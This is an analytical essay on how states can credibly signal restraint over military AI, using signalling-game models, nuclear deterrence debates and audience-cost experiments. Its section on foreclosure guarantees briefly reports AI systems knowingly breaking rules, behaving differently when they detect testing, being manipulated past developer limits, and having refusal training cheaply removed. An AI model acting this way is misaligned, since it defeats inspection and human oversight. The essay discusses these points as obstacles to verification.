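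CSET's examples of tying hands are national policy statements on AI, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. These tie a government's hands only if an audience would notice a breach and punish it. If voters have never heard of a statement and cannot see the system it covers, the statement is still cheap talk. A commitment to test a publicly released model is a better example, because outsiders can ask for the results and embarrass a government that has none.

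The examples of sunk costs are test facilities and requirements to license or register AI algorithms. A test facility fits fairly well because the state can't recover what it spent on construction, though staff and electricity are installment costs. Licensing fits badly because much of the expense falls on the companies that apply, it continues year after year, and the government can end it by repealing the rule. A government also loses something if licensing slows its own AI industry, but that loss builds gradually for as long as the rule lasts.

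A test facility is also useful to the state that builds it. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states would rather spend on things that improve their chances in a war or pay part of its cost in advance. That usefulness doesn't weaken a threat, because a state that means to fight will want the weapons, but it can weaken an assurance. If the facility makes the state's autonomous weapons more reliable, an aggressive state has as much reason to build it as a restrained one, and perhaps more.

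CSET counts sustained verification and chip accounting as installment costs, but their running costs are probably the least important thing about them. A record of which chips ran which jobs makes a rival more likely to discover a broken promise, which strengthens whatever penalty the state faces for breaking it. Such a record could therefore be valuable even if it cost almost nothing to keep, and it would be useless, however expensive, if it tracked the wrong things.

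The weakest fit is between reducible costs and interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. Building them may take extra money or sacrifice some performance, and the developer may recover this through fewer failures. But an aggressive state would recover it too, since its commanders also want weapons they understand. For the cost to be reducible in Quek's sense, the benefit has to depend on keeping the promise. For example, a state that had promised not to launch cyberattacks could spend heavily on an AI system that can only defend its own networks. The state would recover the most from that spending if it stayed on the defensive, although an attacker that expected retaliation would also value the system.

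Most real signals combine several of these types, so a rival has to assess each part separately. A minister who opens a national testing centre may have sunk money into construction, committed a later government to the running costs and staked some personal reputation on the results. The rival should then subtract whatever the state would have spent anyway. Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to research on making AI models follow their written specifications. Developers and governments want that research for their own reasons, so paying for it is weak evidence of restraint unless the government also makes a public promise.

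### Why the difference in cost matters more than its size

Suppose a rival will trust any state that opens a military AI test site to foreign inspectors. Being trusted is worth 4 to a restrained state, which would face fewer countermeasures, and 6 to an aggressive state, which would also get a better chance to exploit the rival. Opening the site means a loss of 2 for the restrained state and 7 for the aggressive state. Overall, the restrained state gains 2 by opening its site, while the aggressive state would lose 1. Only the restrained state opens its site, so the rival is right to trust it.

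Now suppose that opening the site costs both types 5. The restrained state would lose 1 by opening its site, so it keeps the site shut, while the aggressive state gains 1 and opens it. Inspections would cost the restrained state more than before, yet the rival now trusts the aggressive state instead. A rival that worked this out would stop trusting states that open their sites, and then neither type would have a reason to open its site.

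If *v* is the value of being trusted and *c* the cost of the signal, with *R* for restrained and *A* for aggressive, the signal separates the types in the right direction when

$$c_R < v_R \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_A > v_A$$

If both types face the same cost *c*, then *c* must be above 6 and below 4, which is impossible. No equal cost works, however large, as long as aggressive states want trust at least as much as restrained ones do.

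| Cost to restrained state | Cost to aggressive state | Who would open the site to gain trust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | Only the aggressive state |
| 7 | 7 | Neither |
| 2 | 7 | Only the restrained state |
| 0 | 7 | Only the restrained state |

Threats differ from assurances because a state that would carry out its threat usually values the prize more than one that is bluffing. Suppose a disputed island is worth 6 to a state that would fight for it and 4 to one that would not. If the signal costs either state 5, only the state that would fight has reason to pay. Burning money can therefore support a threat in theory, but it is a poor way to support an assurance.

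An honest sender may not need to bear any cost. Biologists long explained honest animal signals by the Handicap Principle, which holds that a signal must be costly to be reliable. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that in a general class of signalling games, the cost to an honest animal doesn't affect whether communication is stable. That cost can be zero or even negative, meaning the animal benefits from signalling. A restrained state might similarly benefit from opening its test site, perhaps because foreign customers would trust its products more. The signal would still work if an aggressive state would lose by copying it.

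The risk of exposure can explain the aggressive state's cost of 7. Suppose that inspections cost any state 2 in disruption and lost secrets, and that an aggressive state also has a forbidden programme whose exposure would cost it 10. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the programme, its expected cost is 2 + 5 = 7. If the state moves most of the programme elsewhere and reduces that chance to 30%, its expected cost falls to 5 and it will open the site too. The signal works only while the chance of exposure is above 40%. A rival should therefore give far more weight to how likely the inspectors are to find something than to how much the state spent on receiving them.

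### Why assurances are harder than threats

Yoder compares two situations in which states try to show each other what they want. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to show that it cares intensely about something and will fight for it. In reassurance, it tries to show that its aims are compatible with a rival's. A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival is unsure of its aims and could protect itself in ways that would hurt the first state. Rival AI powers seem to meet both conditions, since a worried government can restrict the other's access to chips or speed up its own military programme.

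Many statements contain both a threat and an assurance. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's data centre unless the rival pauses a training run must also convince it that pausing will keep the data centre safe. If the rival expects sabotage either way, it has no reason to pause.

A threat is often free for an honest sender, because a leader who will carry it out never pays the cost of backing down. Yoder argues that equally cheap assurances are scarce. Of the signals that scholars have proposed for reassurance, most make even a well-meaning state less secure:

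- A state that reduces its forces or gives up an easy expansion is weaker against third parties as well as against the state it wants to reassure.
- An arms control agreement is convincing only if it favours the other side, because an aggressive state would happily sign one that favoured itself.
- A state that buys only defensive weapons may have to accept less efficient ones, and the other side must be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

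All three problems apply to AI. A state that gives up autonomous weapons to reassure one rival also gives them up against its other enemies. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix also finds them for attackers to use. Yoder points out that where defence is both recognisable and cheaper than offence, many aggressive states will choose it too, so the choice reveals little about a state's intentions.

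Audience costs are also less reliable for assurances. A hawkish public may not punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint towards a rival, especially if the breach seems to have worked. Allies might, but only if they object to the breach, matter to the sender and could plausibly leave the alliance. An ally that depends entirely on the sender's protection has little leverage.

These burdens on honest states help dishonest ones. If restrained governments find every strong assurance about AI too dangerous, they will offer weak ones, which an aggressive government can easily copy. A rival that hears only weak assurances therefore should not conclude that the sender is aggressive.

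### A state that is gaining in AI

A state whose power is growing has a particular reason to hide aggressive aims. If it reveals them while it is still weak, other states can punish it and may stop its rise, so it does better to behave well and wait.

Suppose an aggressive state could gain 3 by using its present AI to coerce a neighbour, but other states would then block its programme. It could instead behave well for five years, losing 1, and then gain 10 if it had achieved a large lead. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of getting the lead, it expects 6 − 1 = 5 from waiting, so it waits. It would act now only if it put the chance below 40%. Among aggressive states, those with the most promising AI programmes therefore have the strongest reason to behave well today. The exception is very ambitious states, which may find the immediate prize too valuable to postpone.

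Yoder uses this logic to explain why American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but it would have done so even if it had hostile plans, because cooperation let it keep growing. The United States responded by hedging.

A state that is pulling ahead in AI should expect the same treatment, even if it is already powerful and has good intentions. Its restraint this year is weak evidence of what it will do once others can no longer punish it. But its threats become more believable, because a state that is prepared to fight today will usually be more willing to fight when it is stronger. To reassure others, such a state should accept binding costs before it has the lead that would still hurt once it does.

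The other side can easily make the opposite mistake of treating every failure to cooperate as hostile. Yoder notes that a well-meaning rising state may leave a stronger one to provide things that benefit both. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was merely taking advantage of British free trade. A government that declines to help fund international AI testing may also be free-riding.

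An action's aim can also be unclear. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A state that wants to reassure a rival will say its actions serve whichever aim worries the rival least. For example, a government that builds a fleet of autonomous ships can say they are for guarding fisheries. It gives up nothing by saying so, unlike the state in Trager's model that admits one issue matters less to it than another.

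Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. The worried state can take limited precautions whatever the other side does, so that an aggressive state gains less by pretending to be restrained. In the test-site example, suppose that the rival builds cyber defences that matter only if somebody attacks. Being trusted might still be worth 4 to a restrained state but only 3 to an aggressive one, so even if the signal cost both states 3.5, only the restrained one would send it. Another remedy is to relax some constraint on the rising state and watch how it uses its freedom. For AI this might mean allowing exports of a limited class of chips, though the exporter would have to be able to tolerate the consequences if the rising state proved aggressive.

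### Accidental signals, conflicting signals and secrets

CSET warns that governments can send unintended signals and incur unexpected costs. American statements supporting "democratic AI", which respects privacy and human rights, may alienate partners that do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) points out that evacuating civilians as a precaution during a crisis can look like a step towards war. A government that disconnected its power grid from outside networks for fear of an AI accident could likewise look as if it were preparing a cyberattack and expecting retaliation.

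A reform meant to reassure a rival can alarm it instead. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might signal restraint by amending its military directive on autonomous weapons or by tightening oversight of its most secret programmes. But they caution that a rival might take either change as evidence that the United States had discovered a new AI capability worth regulating. The government would then have harmed itself politically at home and made its rival more anxious.

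Signals can also contradict each other. Suppose a rival thought a state was 50% likely to be restrained, and an assurance raised that to 75%, as the demanding statement did in the earlier example. If the rival then learns of a secret weapons budget, and it would expect to find such a budget in 20% of restrained states and 60% of aggressive ones, its estimate should fall back to 50%. This assumes that the assurance and the budget are independent among states of the same type.

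Companies can also contradict a government's message. They judge the costs of their announcements by commercial standards, and a product launch that impresses investors may alarm a foreign army. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. CSET thinks matching messages from governments and companies can make a commitment more credible. It also recommends that governments include costly signals in war games and in talks with competitors, where each side can find out how the other interprets them.

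The hardest trade-off CSET names is between transparency and security. An honest state's test site may contain the methods behind its best models or evidence of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and its records may include private data. If protecting all this raises the restrained state's cost of inspection from 2 to 5, it will keep the site closed because being trusted is worth only 4.

CSET argues that governments can choose how and to whom they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. The covers that New START allowed over warheads protected an honest state's secrets without making cheating much easier. Inspectors of AI systems might similarly confirm that a test took place, and see its result, without getting a copy of the model. But a cover can hide a forbidden programme as well as a legitimate secret. In the test-site example, covers that bring the restrained state's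 cost back down to 2 would restore the signal only if inspectors still had more than a 40% chance of finding the forbidden programme.

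## A formal model of promising restraint before gaining a decisive AI lead

The test-site example assumed that a state would suffer if its rival stopped trusting it, but a state with a large enough lead in AI might not. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* includes a formal model of this case, in which a state expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to reassure a rival beforehand. The same reasoning applies to any state that is well ahead, not only the United States.

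A rival that doesn't trust the promise can start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Fearon's 1995 article included a second explanation, besides the incentive to misrepresent, for wars that both sides would rather avoid. Even states that know everything about each other may fight if one of them cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Both would do better if Weakville handed over 80% of the expected spoils, but Weakville has little reason to agree if Strongland could take the payment and come back for more. Delaney thinks AI makes this problem particularly severe, because nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage for breaking its earlier treaties.

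### The players, the dates and the payoffs

The model has two players, a leading state and a rival, and three dates:

- At the first date, chance makes the leading state restrained or aggressive. Both players know the odds, but only the leading state knows the result. It then chooses a signal with a cost of *m*, which can be zero.
- At the second date, the rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
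- At the third date, the leading state has its decisive advantage and either uses it to dominate the rival or leaves it unused.

If there is no war and no domination, each side's payoff is 0 before any signalling costs. A preventive war lowers each side's payoff by *c*. Domination lowers the rival's payoff by *V<sub>B</sub>*, which is more than *c*, and gives the dominating state a gain of *V<sub>D</sub>* if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Patell and Guest use only letters, but the examples below set *c* at 2, *V<sub>D</sub>* at 5 and *V<sub>B</sub>* at 20.

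Suppose the leading state sends no signal and the rival thinks there is a probability *q* that it will face domination. Waiting then costs the rival *qV<sub>B</sub>* on average, and war costs *c*, so the rival waits only if

$$q \le \frac{c}{V_B} = \frac{2}{20} = 10\%$$

A rival that is 80% confident that the leading state is restrained will therefore attack, because it would lose 4 on average by waiting. If the leading state really is restrained, each side loses 2 in a needless war.

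The leading state can try to prevent this with any of Quek's four kinds of cost. The table shows the leading state's payoffs, where *G* is the gain from domination (5 for an aggressive state and 0 for a restrained one).

| Kind of cost | If the rival attacks | If the state uses its lead | If it leaves the lead unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *G* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment cost | −*c* | *G* − *m* | −*m* |
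| Tying hands | −*c* | *G* − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −*c* − *m* | *G* − *m* | 0 |

### Why sunk costs fail

With a sunk cost, *m* appears in both of the last two columns, so an aggressive state will dominate the rival however much it has spent. The signal can help only if restrained states send it and aggressive ones don't.

States will not sort themselves this way, because an aggressive state would pay any sum that a restrained state would. A restrained state that pays and avoids war ends up with −*m*, compared with −2 if it stays silent and the rival attacks, so it will pay at most 2. An aggressive state that pays and avoids war goes on to dominate the rival and ends up with 5 − *m*, which is better than −2 as long as *m* is below 7.

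The result is the same with other numbers, because the restrained state will give up at most *c*, while the aggressive one will give up as much as *c* + *V<sub>D</sub>*, which is always more.

Installment costs fail for the same reason, even though the state avoids the later installments if war breaks out. The limits are again 2 and 7.

### Tying hands binds both types

If the leading state ties its hands, it loses *m* only if it uses its lead to dominate the rival. An aggressive state then gets 5 − *m* by dominating and 0 by holding back, so it holds back if *m* is at least 5.

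Both types will make such a promise, because each gets 0 if it does and −2 if it refuses and the rival attacks. The rival learns nothing about which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know, because neither type will dominate it. This is a pooling equilibrium, which earlier sections treated as a failure of communication. Here it keeps the peace because the promise changes what an aggressive state wants to do.

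The penalty for breaking the promise has to meet the whole threshold. If the penalty is 4, an aggressive state still gains 1 by breaking the promise, so the rival is no safer than without one. In practice, a rival would not know the exact threshold. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading state is aggressive, and that an aggressive state's gain before any penalty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a penalty of 5 leaves a 25% chance of domination, so the rival attacks. A penalty of 8 cuts the chance to 10%, which is just low enough to prevent an attack. If the rival were 80% confident that the leading state was restrained, a penalty of 5 would be enough. Evidence about a state's character can therefore make up for a weaker promise, even though the promise itself reveals nothing about that character.

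Reducible costs, such as AI chips placed in another country's custody, work in much the same way, and the threshold is again 5. But here the state also loses *m* if the rival attacks anyway, so a restrained state could end up with −7 after making an honest promise.

### Making the two types behave differently

Tying hands can't separate the types in this version of the model, because promising never harms an aggressive state. At worst, the state keeps the promise and gets 0, which is better than war.

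Patell and Guest then add a cost, *r*, that only an aggressive state bears if it leaves its lead unused. It may bear this cost because it is more afraid than a restrained state that the rival will build its own powerful AI and wipe out the lead. Suppose *r* is 3 and breaking the promise costs 8. An aggressive state that promises ends up with −3 whether it keeps its word or breaks it. War costs it only 2, so it refuses to promise. A restrained state promises and gets 0, so the rival can tell the two apart. For this to work, *r* has to be at least *c*, and *m* at least *V<sub>D</sub>* + *c*.

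The table shows what an aggressive state would do if the rival attacked only states that refused to promise.

| Cost of breaking the promise | If *r* is 0 | If *r* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Promises, then breaks its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 6 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 7.5 | Promises and keeps its word | Refuses, and the rival attacks |
| 8 | Promises and keeps its word | Refuses, and the rival attacks |

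Separation isn't clearly better. If the two types are equally likely, separation leads to war half the time, while a promise that binds both types leads to no war. Separation also requires an aggressive state to prefer war now to leaving its lead unused. A very fearful government might, but most would presumably sign the promise and look for a way around it. Adding *r* doesn't make sunk costs separate the types, because an aggressive state would still accept a loss of up to 7 for the chance to use its lead.

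### The power-shift problem

The cost *m* has to be high enough at the third date, when the leading state decides whether to keep its promise. But the state makes that promise earlier, when other countries can still hurt it. By the third date, a decisive advantage could make the cost of losing its reputation abroad negligible, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem.

Suppose the penalty for breaking the promise, *m*, is 6 today, with 4 imposed by allies and trading partners and 2 by the state's own voters. If the state's AI lead makes the foreign penalty ineffective, *m* falls to 2 and an aggressive state breaks its promise. *V<sub>D</sub>* may also rise, since more powerful AI could make domination easier and more profitable. A rival that foresees this should base its plans on the lower penalty.

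Patell and Guest doubt that the cost would fall to zero. A state that destroyed its reputation would have to rule as a tyrant, when it could have outgrown its rivals and enjoyed their goodwill. But they think this remaining cost is probably too small on its own to make a promise credible.

Rivals might still agree on mutual restraint while neither knows who will lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both might sign. But the winner would have no incentive to share once it had won, so the agreement would need a penalty still large enough to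 deter the winner from breaking its promise.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is automatic degradation, a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone else's power. Evidence that a state had launched a first strike would automatically lock or destroy some of its own key assets, for instance by cutting power to its most important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a rival could fake evidence of a strike to disable the state's data centres, and the state could evade the penalty by building new systems without the trigger.

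### The type-shift problem

The leading state may also turn aggressive after it has made its promise, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. In their appendix, a restrained state becomes aggressive before the third date with probability *p*. The rival then expects to lose *pV<sub>B</sub>* by waiting, so it waits only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

With the numbers used here, the limit is again 10%, which is strict. A state with a 3% chance of turning aggressive each year would exceed it within four years, since the total risk would be about 9% after three years and 11% after four.

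Patell and Guest use this bound to show how the tying-hands equilibrium can break down, but the bound doesn't follow from a change of type alone. In that equilibrium *m* is at least *V<sub>D</sub>*, so even a state that is aggressive from the start keeps its word. A state that turns aggressive later faces the same choice and should do the same. For example, if *m* is 6 and *V<sub>D</sub>* is 5, the rival is safe even if *p* is 100%.

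The bound matters only if the change makes the gain exceed the cost. For example, a new government might value domination at 9 when breaking the old promise costs only 6. Patell and Guest seem to mean something like this when they write that the original costs may no longer be enough to bind decision-makers once the lead arrives. The power shift could have the same effect by reducing *m*. It therefore makes more sense to apply the 10% limit to the probability that the gain will exceed the cost, for whatever reason, when the state chooses.

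The bound can also apply without any change in *V<sub>D</sub>* or *m* when the promise separates the types. If *r* is 3 and a state loses 7.5 by breaking the promise, only restrained states make it. But a state that later turned aggressive would break the promise, because it would get −2.5 by doing so and −3 by keeping it. The rival then has to worry about any *p* above 10%. Raising the loss from breaking the promise above 8 would solve the problem, because even a state that turned aggressive would then keep it.

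Governments can do a little to reduce *p* or a rival's estimate of it. Patell and Guest suggest continuing diplomatic contact, which gives the rival new evidence about a government's aims, and appointing officials with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

### Removing the option altogether

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, measures taken now that would make domination impossible later. In the model, such a guarantee removes the option of using the lead, so the rival would no longer have to estimate *V<sub>D</sub>* or *m*, and it wouldn't matter if the state's type changed.

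The state could guarantee that it won't build any AI able to invent revolutionary weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run highly effective influence campaigns abroad. Keeping this guarantee would take deliberate work, because such abilities may emerge on their own as AI becomes more capable in general. Alternatively, the state could guarantee that its AI systems would refuse to use such abilities against other countries, even if its own government ordered them to.

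Refusal depends on steering AI behaviour reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. Developers can write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, but users have repeatedly got models to do things that developers had tried to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some AI systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. They cite investigations from August 2026 into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

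Even if the guarantee worked, the rival would have to verify it. It would need to be confident that the AI systems it knew about were harmless, and that there were no dangerous systems it didn't know about. Suppose it was 95% sure of the first claim and 90% sure of the second, and that the two were independent. There would be a 14.5% chance that at least one claim was false, which is too high if the rival is certain that the state is aggressive. If it thinks aggression is only 50% likely, the risk of domination falls to about 7%, which is low enough for it to wait.

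Testing the known systems may not show how they would behave later. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a model that refuses during an inspection might comply afterwards. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The rival would therefore need proof that nobody had altered the model since the inspection.

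To rule out secret systems, inspectors would have to account for most of a country's computing power. Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), discusses reducing "dark compute", the computing power whose use nobody can explain, to an acceptable level. But a state can operate data centres in other countries, and the acceptable level would fall over time as better algorithms allow states to do more with the same chips.

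A harmless AI system could also contribute to harmful inventions. If it helped scientists develop new materials or sensors, the military could use these against a rival without further help from the AI. To prevent this, the guarantee would also have to cover research with civilian uses, and the country might then lose many of the benefits it wanted from AI.

Finally, AI systems increasingly help build their successors. A guarantee about this year's system has little value if that system can help build a successor without the guarantee next year. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But this would be technically very hard and would conflict with the need to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also lock in bad principles permanently.

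A narrower version would apply to weapons. "Active shields", an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that work only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the country's arsenal, since otherwise it could attack with the rest. They would also have to detect attacks reliably, even though their owner might try to fake one and an enemy might try to hide a real one. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile inside a certain country's airspace, only requires the missile to detect its location. But the rival would still need to check that nobody had removed the lock or built replacements without it.

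### When the lead is uncertain

So far the rival has assumed that the leading state will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case, in which a credible promise would take a great deal of policy work and probably technical breakthroughs. They think restraint becomes much more feasible once the rival has realistic doubts about that advantage, because it may turn out to be impossible, temporary or unwanted.

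The rival's estimate *q* is then the product of several probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the lead will become decisive, a 60% chance that it will last long enough to use and a 50% chance that the state will want to use it. The rival then puts the risk of domination at 15% and attacks. If a set of modest signals, none of them conclusive, reduces the last figure to 30%, the risk falls to 9% and the rival waits.

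Uncertainty about gaining a decisive lead doesn't help sunk costs separate the types, though. If the chance of a decisive lead is only 10%, an aggressive state will still accept a sunk cost of up to 2.5 to avoid war, while a restrained state will accept only up to 2.

Estimates of whether a decisive lead is possible differ widely. Delaney puts the probability above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone, and suggests that the country might gain such a lead by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, inventing overwhelming weapons or finding a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. A commenter on the post put the probability below 10%. With the numbers used here, the difference between these estimates would decide whether there was a war. At below 10%, the rival would wait even if it was sure that the leading state was aggressive. At 50%, it would wait only if it put the chance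 that the leading state would use its advantage at 20% or less.

Fearon, whose signalling model Patell and Guest adapted, is among the sceptics. In the Perry World House volume, he argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He thinks economic size wouldn't be enough, because the United States already has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and still can't safely invade it. To attack a nuclear state with confidence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

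To carry out a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of hardware that nobody could test together under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be harder still, and a rival could get around it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country. He allows that an AI that could control people's minds would change this assessment, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry by then.

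In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment likewise stress that nobody can rehearse a first strike or a malware attack on the real target. The episode summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, considers a strike that destroys 95% of an arsenal. If Russia had deployed the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed, about 78 would survive such a strike. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) also sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

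In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite, that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. The sceptics appeal to physics, untested hardware and the defender's countermeasures, so their case doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. But countermeasures take time. Fearon himself accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are, and that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous.

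If the sceptics are right, promises of restraint also become easier to keep. A state that still faces nuclear retaliation has less to gain from aggression, so *V<sub>D</sub>* is lower, and other countries can still punish it, so *m* doesn't collapse. If the most it could gain were a minor concession worth 1, a reputational cost of just over 1 would be enough to make it keep its promise.

A lead could also be real but short. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a threshold first, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A state that expects others to catch up has to consider how they will treat it afterwards, which weakens the power-shift problem. But a short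 lead may tempt an aggressive state to act before the lead disappears, as the cost *r* implies.

Or the leading state may not want to dominate anyone. According to the Winter-Levy and Lalwani episode summary, ethical, political and normative constraints kept the United States from using nuclear weapons for conquest when it was the only country that had them. This is evidence that a government can hold a great military advantage without exploiting it fully. But it is a single case, and the early American arsenal was small, so conquest might not have been realistic anyway.

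### How likely is the rival to attack?

The model also assumes that a preventive war would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr 2026) argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the leading state, the rival would tolerate a 20% risk of domination instead of 10%. If the war might go nuclear, *c* would be much higher and so would the rival's tolerance. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans lead and copy them quickly.

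Rendall and colleagues share many of these doubts. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

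A worried state can also reduce what it would lose. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make itself more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces, however the race turns out. In the model, a rival that did this and reduced its loss under domination from 20 to 8 could tolerate a 25% risk before war became the better choice.

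## Experiments on whether the public punishes leaders who break their word

In the earlier example, a growing AI lead made foreign penalties ineffective, and the only penalty left came from the state's own voters. Political scientists have argued for three decades about whether voters impose such penalties. Most of their evidence concerns threats to use force, whereas most declarations about AI promise restraint, so the results apply only partly to AI.

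### Fearon's argument

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

Suppose war would cost a willing leader 4 and a reluctant one 10, and each week of confrontation adds 1 to the audience cost of backing down. After four weeks, the willing leader would rather fight than give way. The reluctant leader would not reach that point until week ten. Because the cost of retreat rises every week, the reluctant leader does better to retreat early. A rival that has watched a leader hold out for more than four weeks should therefore take the threat of war much more seriously than it did at the start. If audience costs rose by 2 a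 week, the willing leader would reach that point in two weeks.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. In a later model of the same kind, however, a strong audience can undermine a democracy's diplomacy if the prize is worth little compared with the cost of attacking, or if the states are already likely to be willing to fight for it.

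The same mechanism could in principle support an assurance, but in Fearon's model the political penalty for backing down grows because the public is watching a confrontation. Voters may forget a pledge about AI within weeks, so the penalty for breaking it could just as easily shrink over time.

### Experiments on broken threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments within American opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and in the others the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in every version, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues), a later experiment based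 on the same scenario, gives the penalty Tomz found as 16 percentage points.

Tomz found a penalty for backing down across a wide range of conditions. The penalty was larger when the president had first escalated further, for instance by displaying military force. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another.

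However, some voters who punish a president for an empty threat may be objecting to the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) used an experiment to separate the punishment for inconsistency from the punishment for threatening force at all, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the reasons for punishment vary considerably with the leader's constituency. Leaders face the belligerence cost even if they carry out the threat, which is why Quek notes that audience costs may not be a pure case of tying hands.

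The results from Levy and colleagues can be used to roughly separate disapproval of inconsistency from disapproval of belligerence. In their survey, 51% of respondents approved of a president who promised to stay out and did so, 53% of one who threatened to intervene and did so, and 29% of one who threatened to intervene and then did nothing. If voters had disliked belligerence in general, approval should have been lower for the president who carried out the threat than for the one who kept the promise to stay out. Nearly all of the 22-point gap between the two presidents who stayed out therefore seems to be a penalty for inconsistency. But the averages could hide opposite reactions, with some respondents disliking the war and others welcoming it.

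In later surveys, hawks worried about how inconsistency would affect their country's reputation, while doves worried equally about the damage from belligerence and intervention. A broken promise to limit military AI might therefore offend doves as both inconsistent and belligerent, whereas hawks might dislike the inconsistency but welcome the weapons. A rival would then have more reason to trust a promise of restraint from a leader who depended on dovish voters.

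### Experiments on broken promises of restraint

Abraham Lincoln promised in his 1861 inaugural address not to invade the Southern states. By the end of June, after the South attacked Fort Sumter, he was holding councils of war to authorise an offensive in Virginia. Levy and colleagues use the case to point out that the theory overlooks leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it. If voters punish inconsistency, they should punish these leaders too.

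They tested this in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents were younger, more educated and more often male than the general population, but the results were similar within subgroups. All read about the same invasion, and the researchers varied what the president said and then did, and whether the president had an excuse for changing course. The table shows the share who approved.

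| What the president said at first | Kept to it | Did the opposite | Did the opposite after receiving new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 51% | 41% | 51% |
| The United States would send forces if the attack continued | 53% | 29% | 65% |

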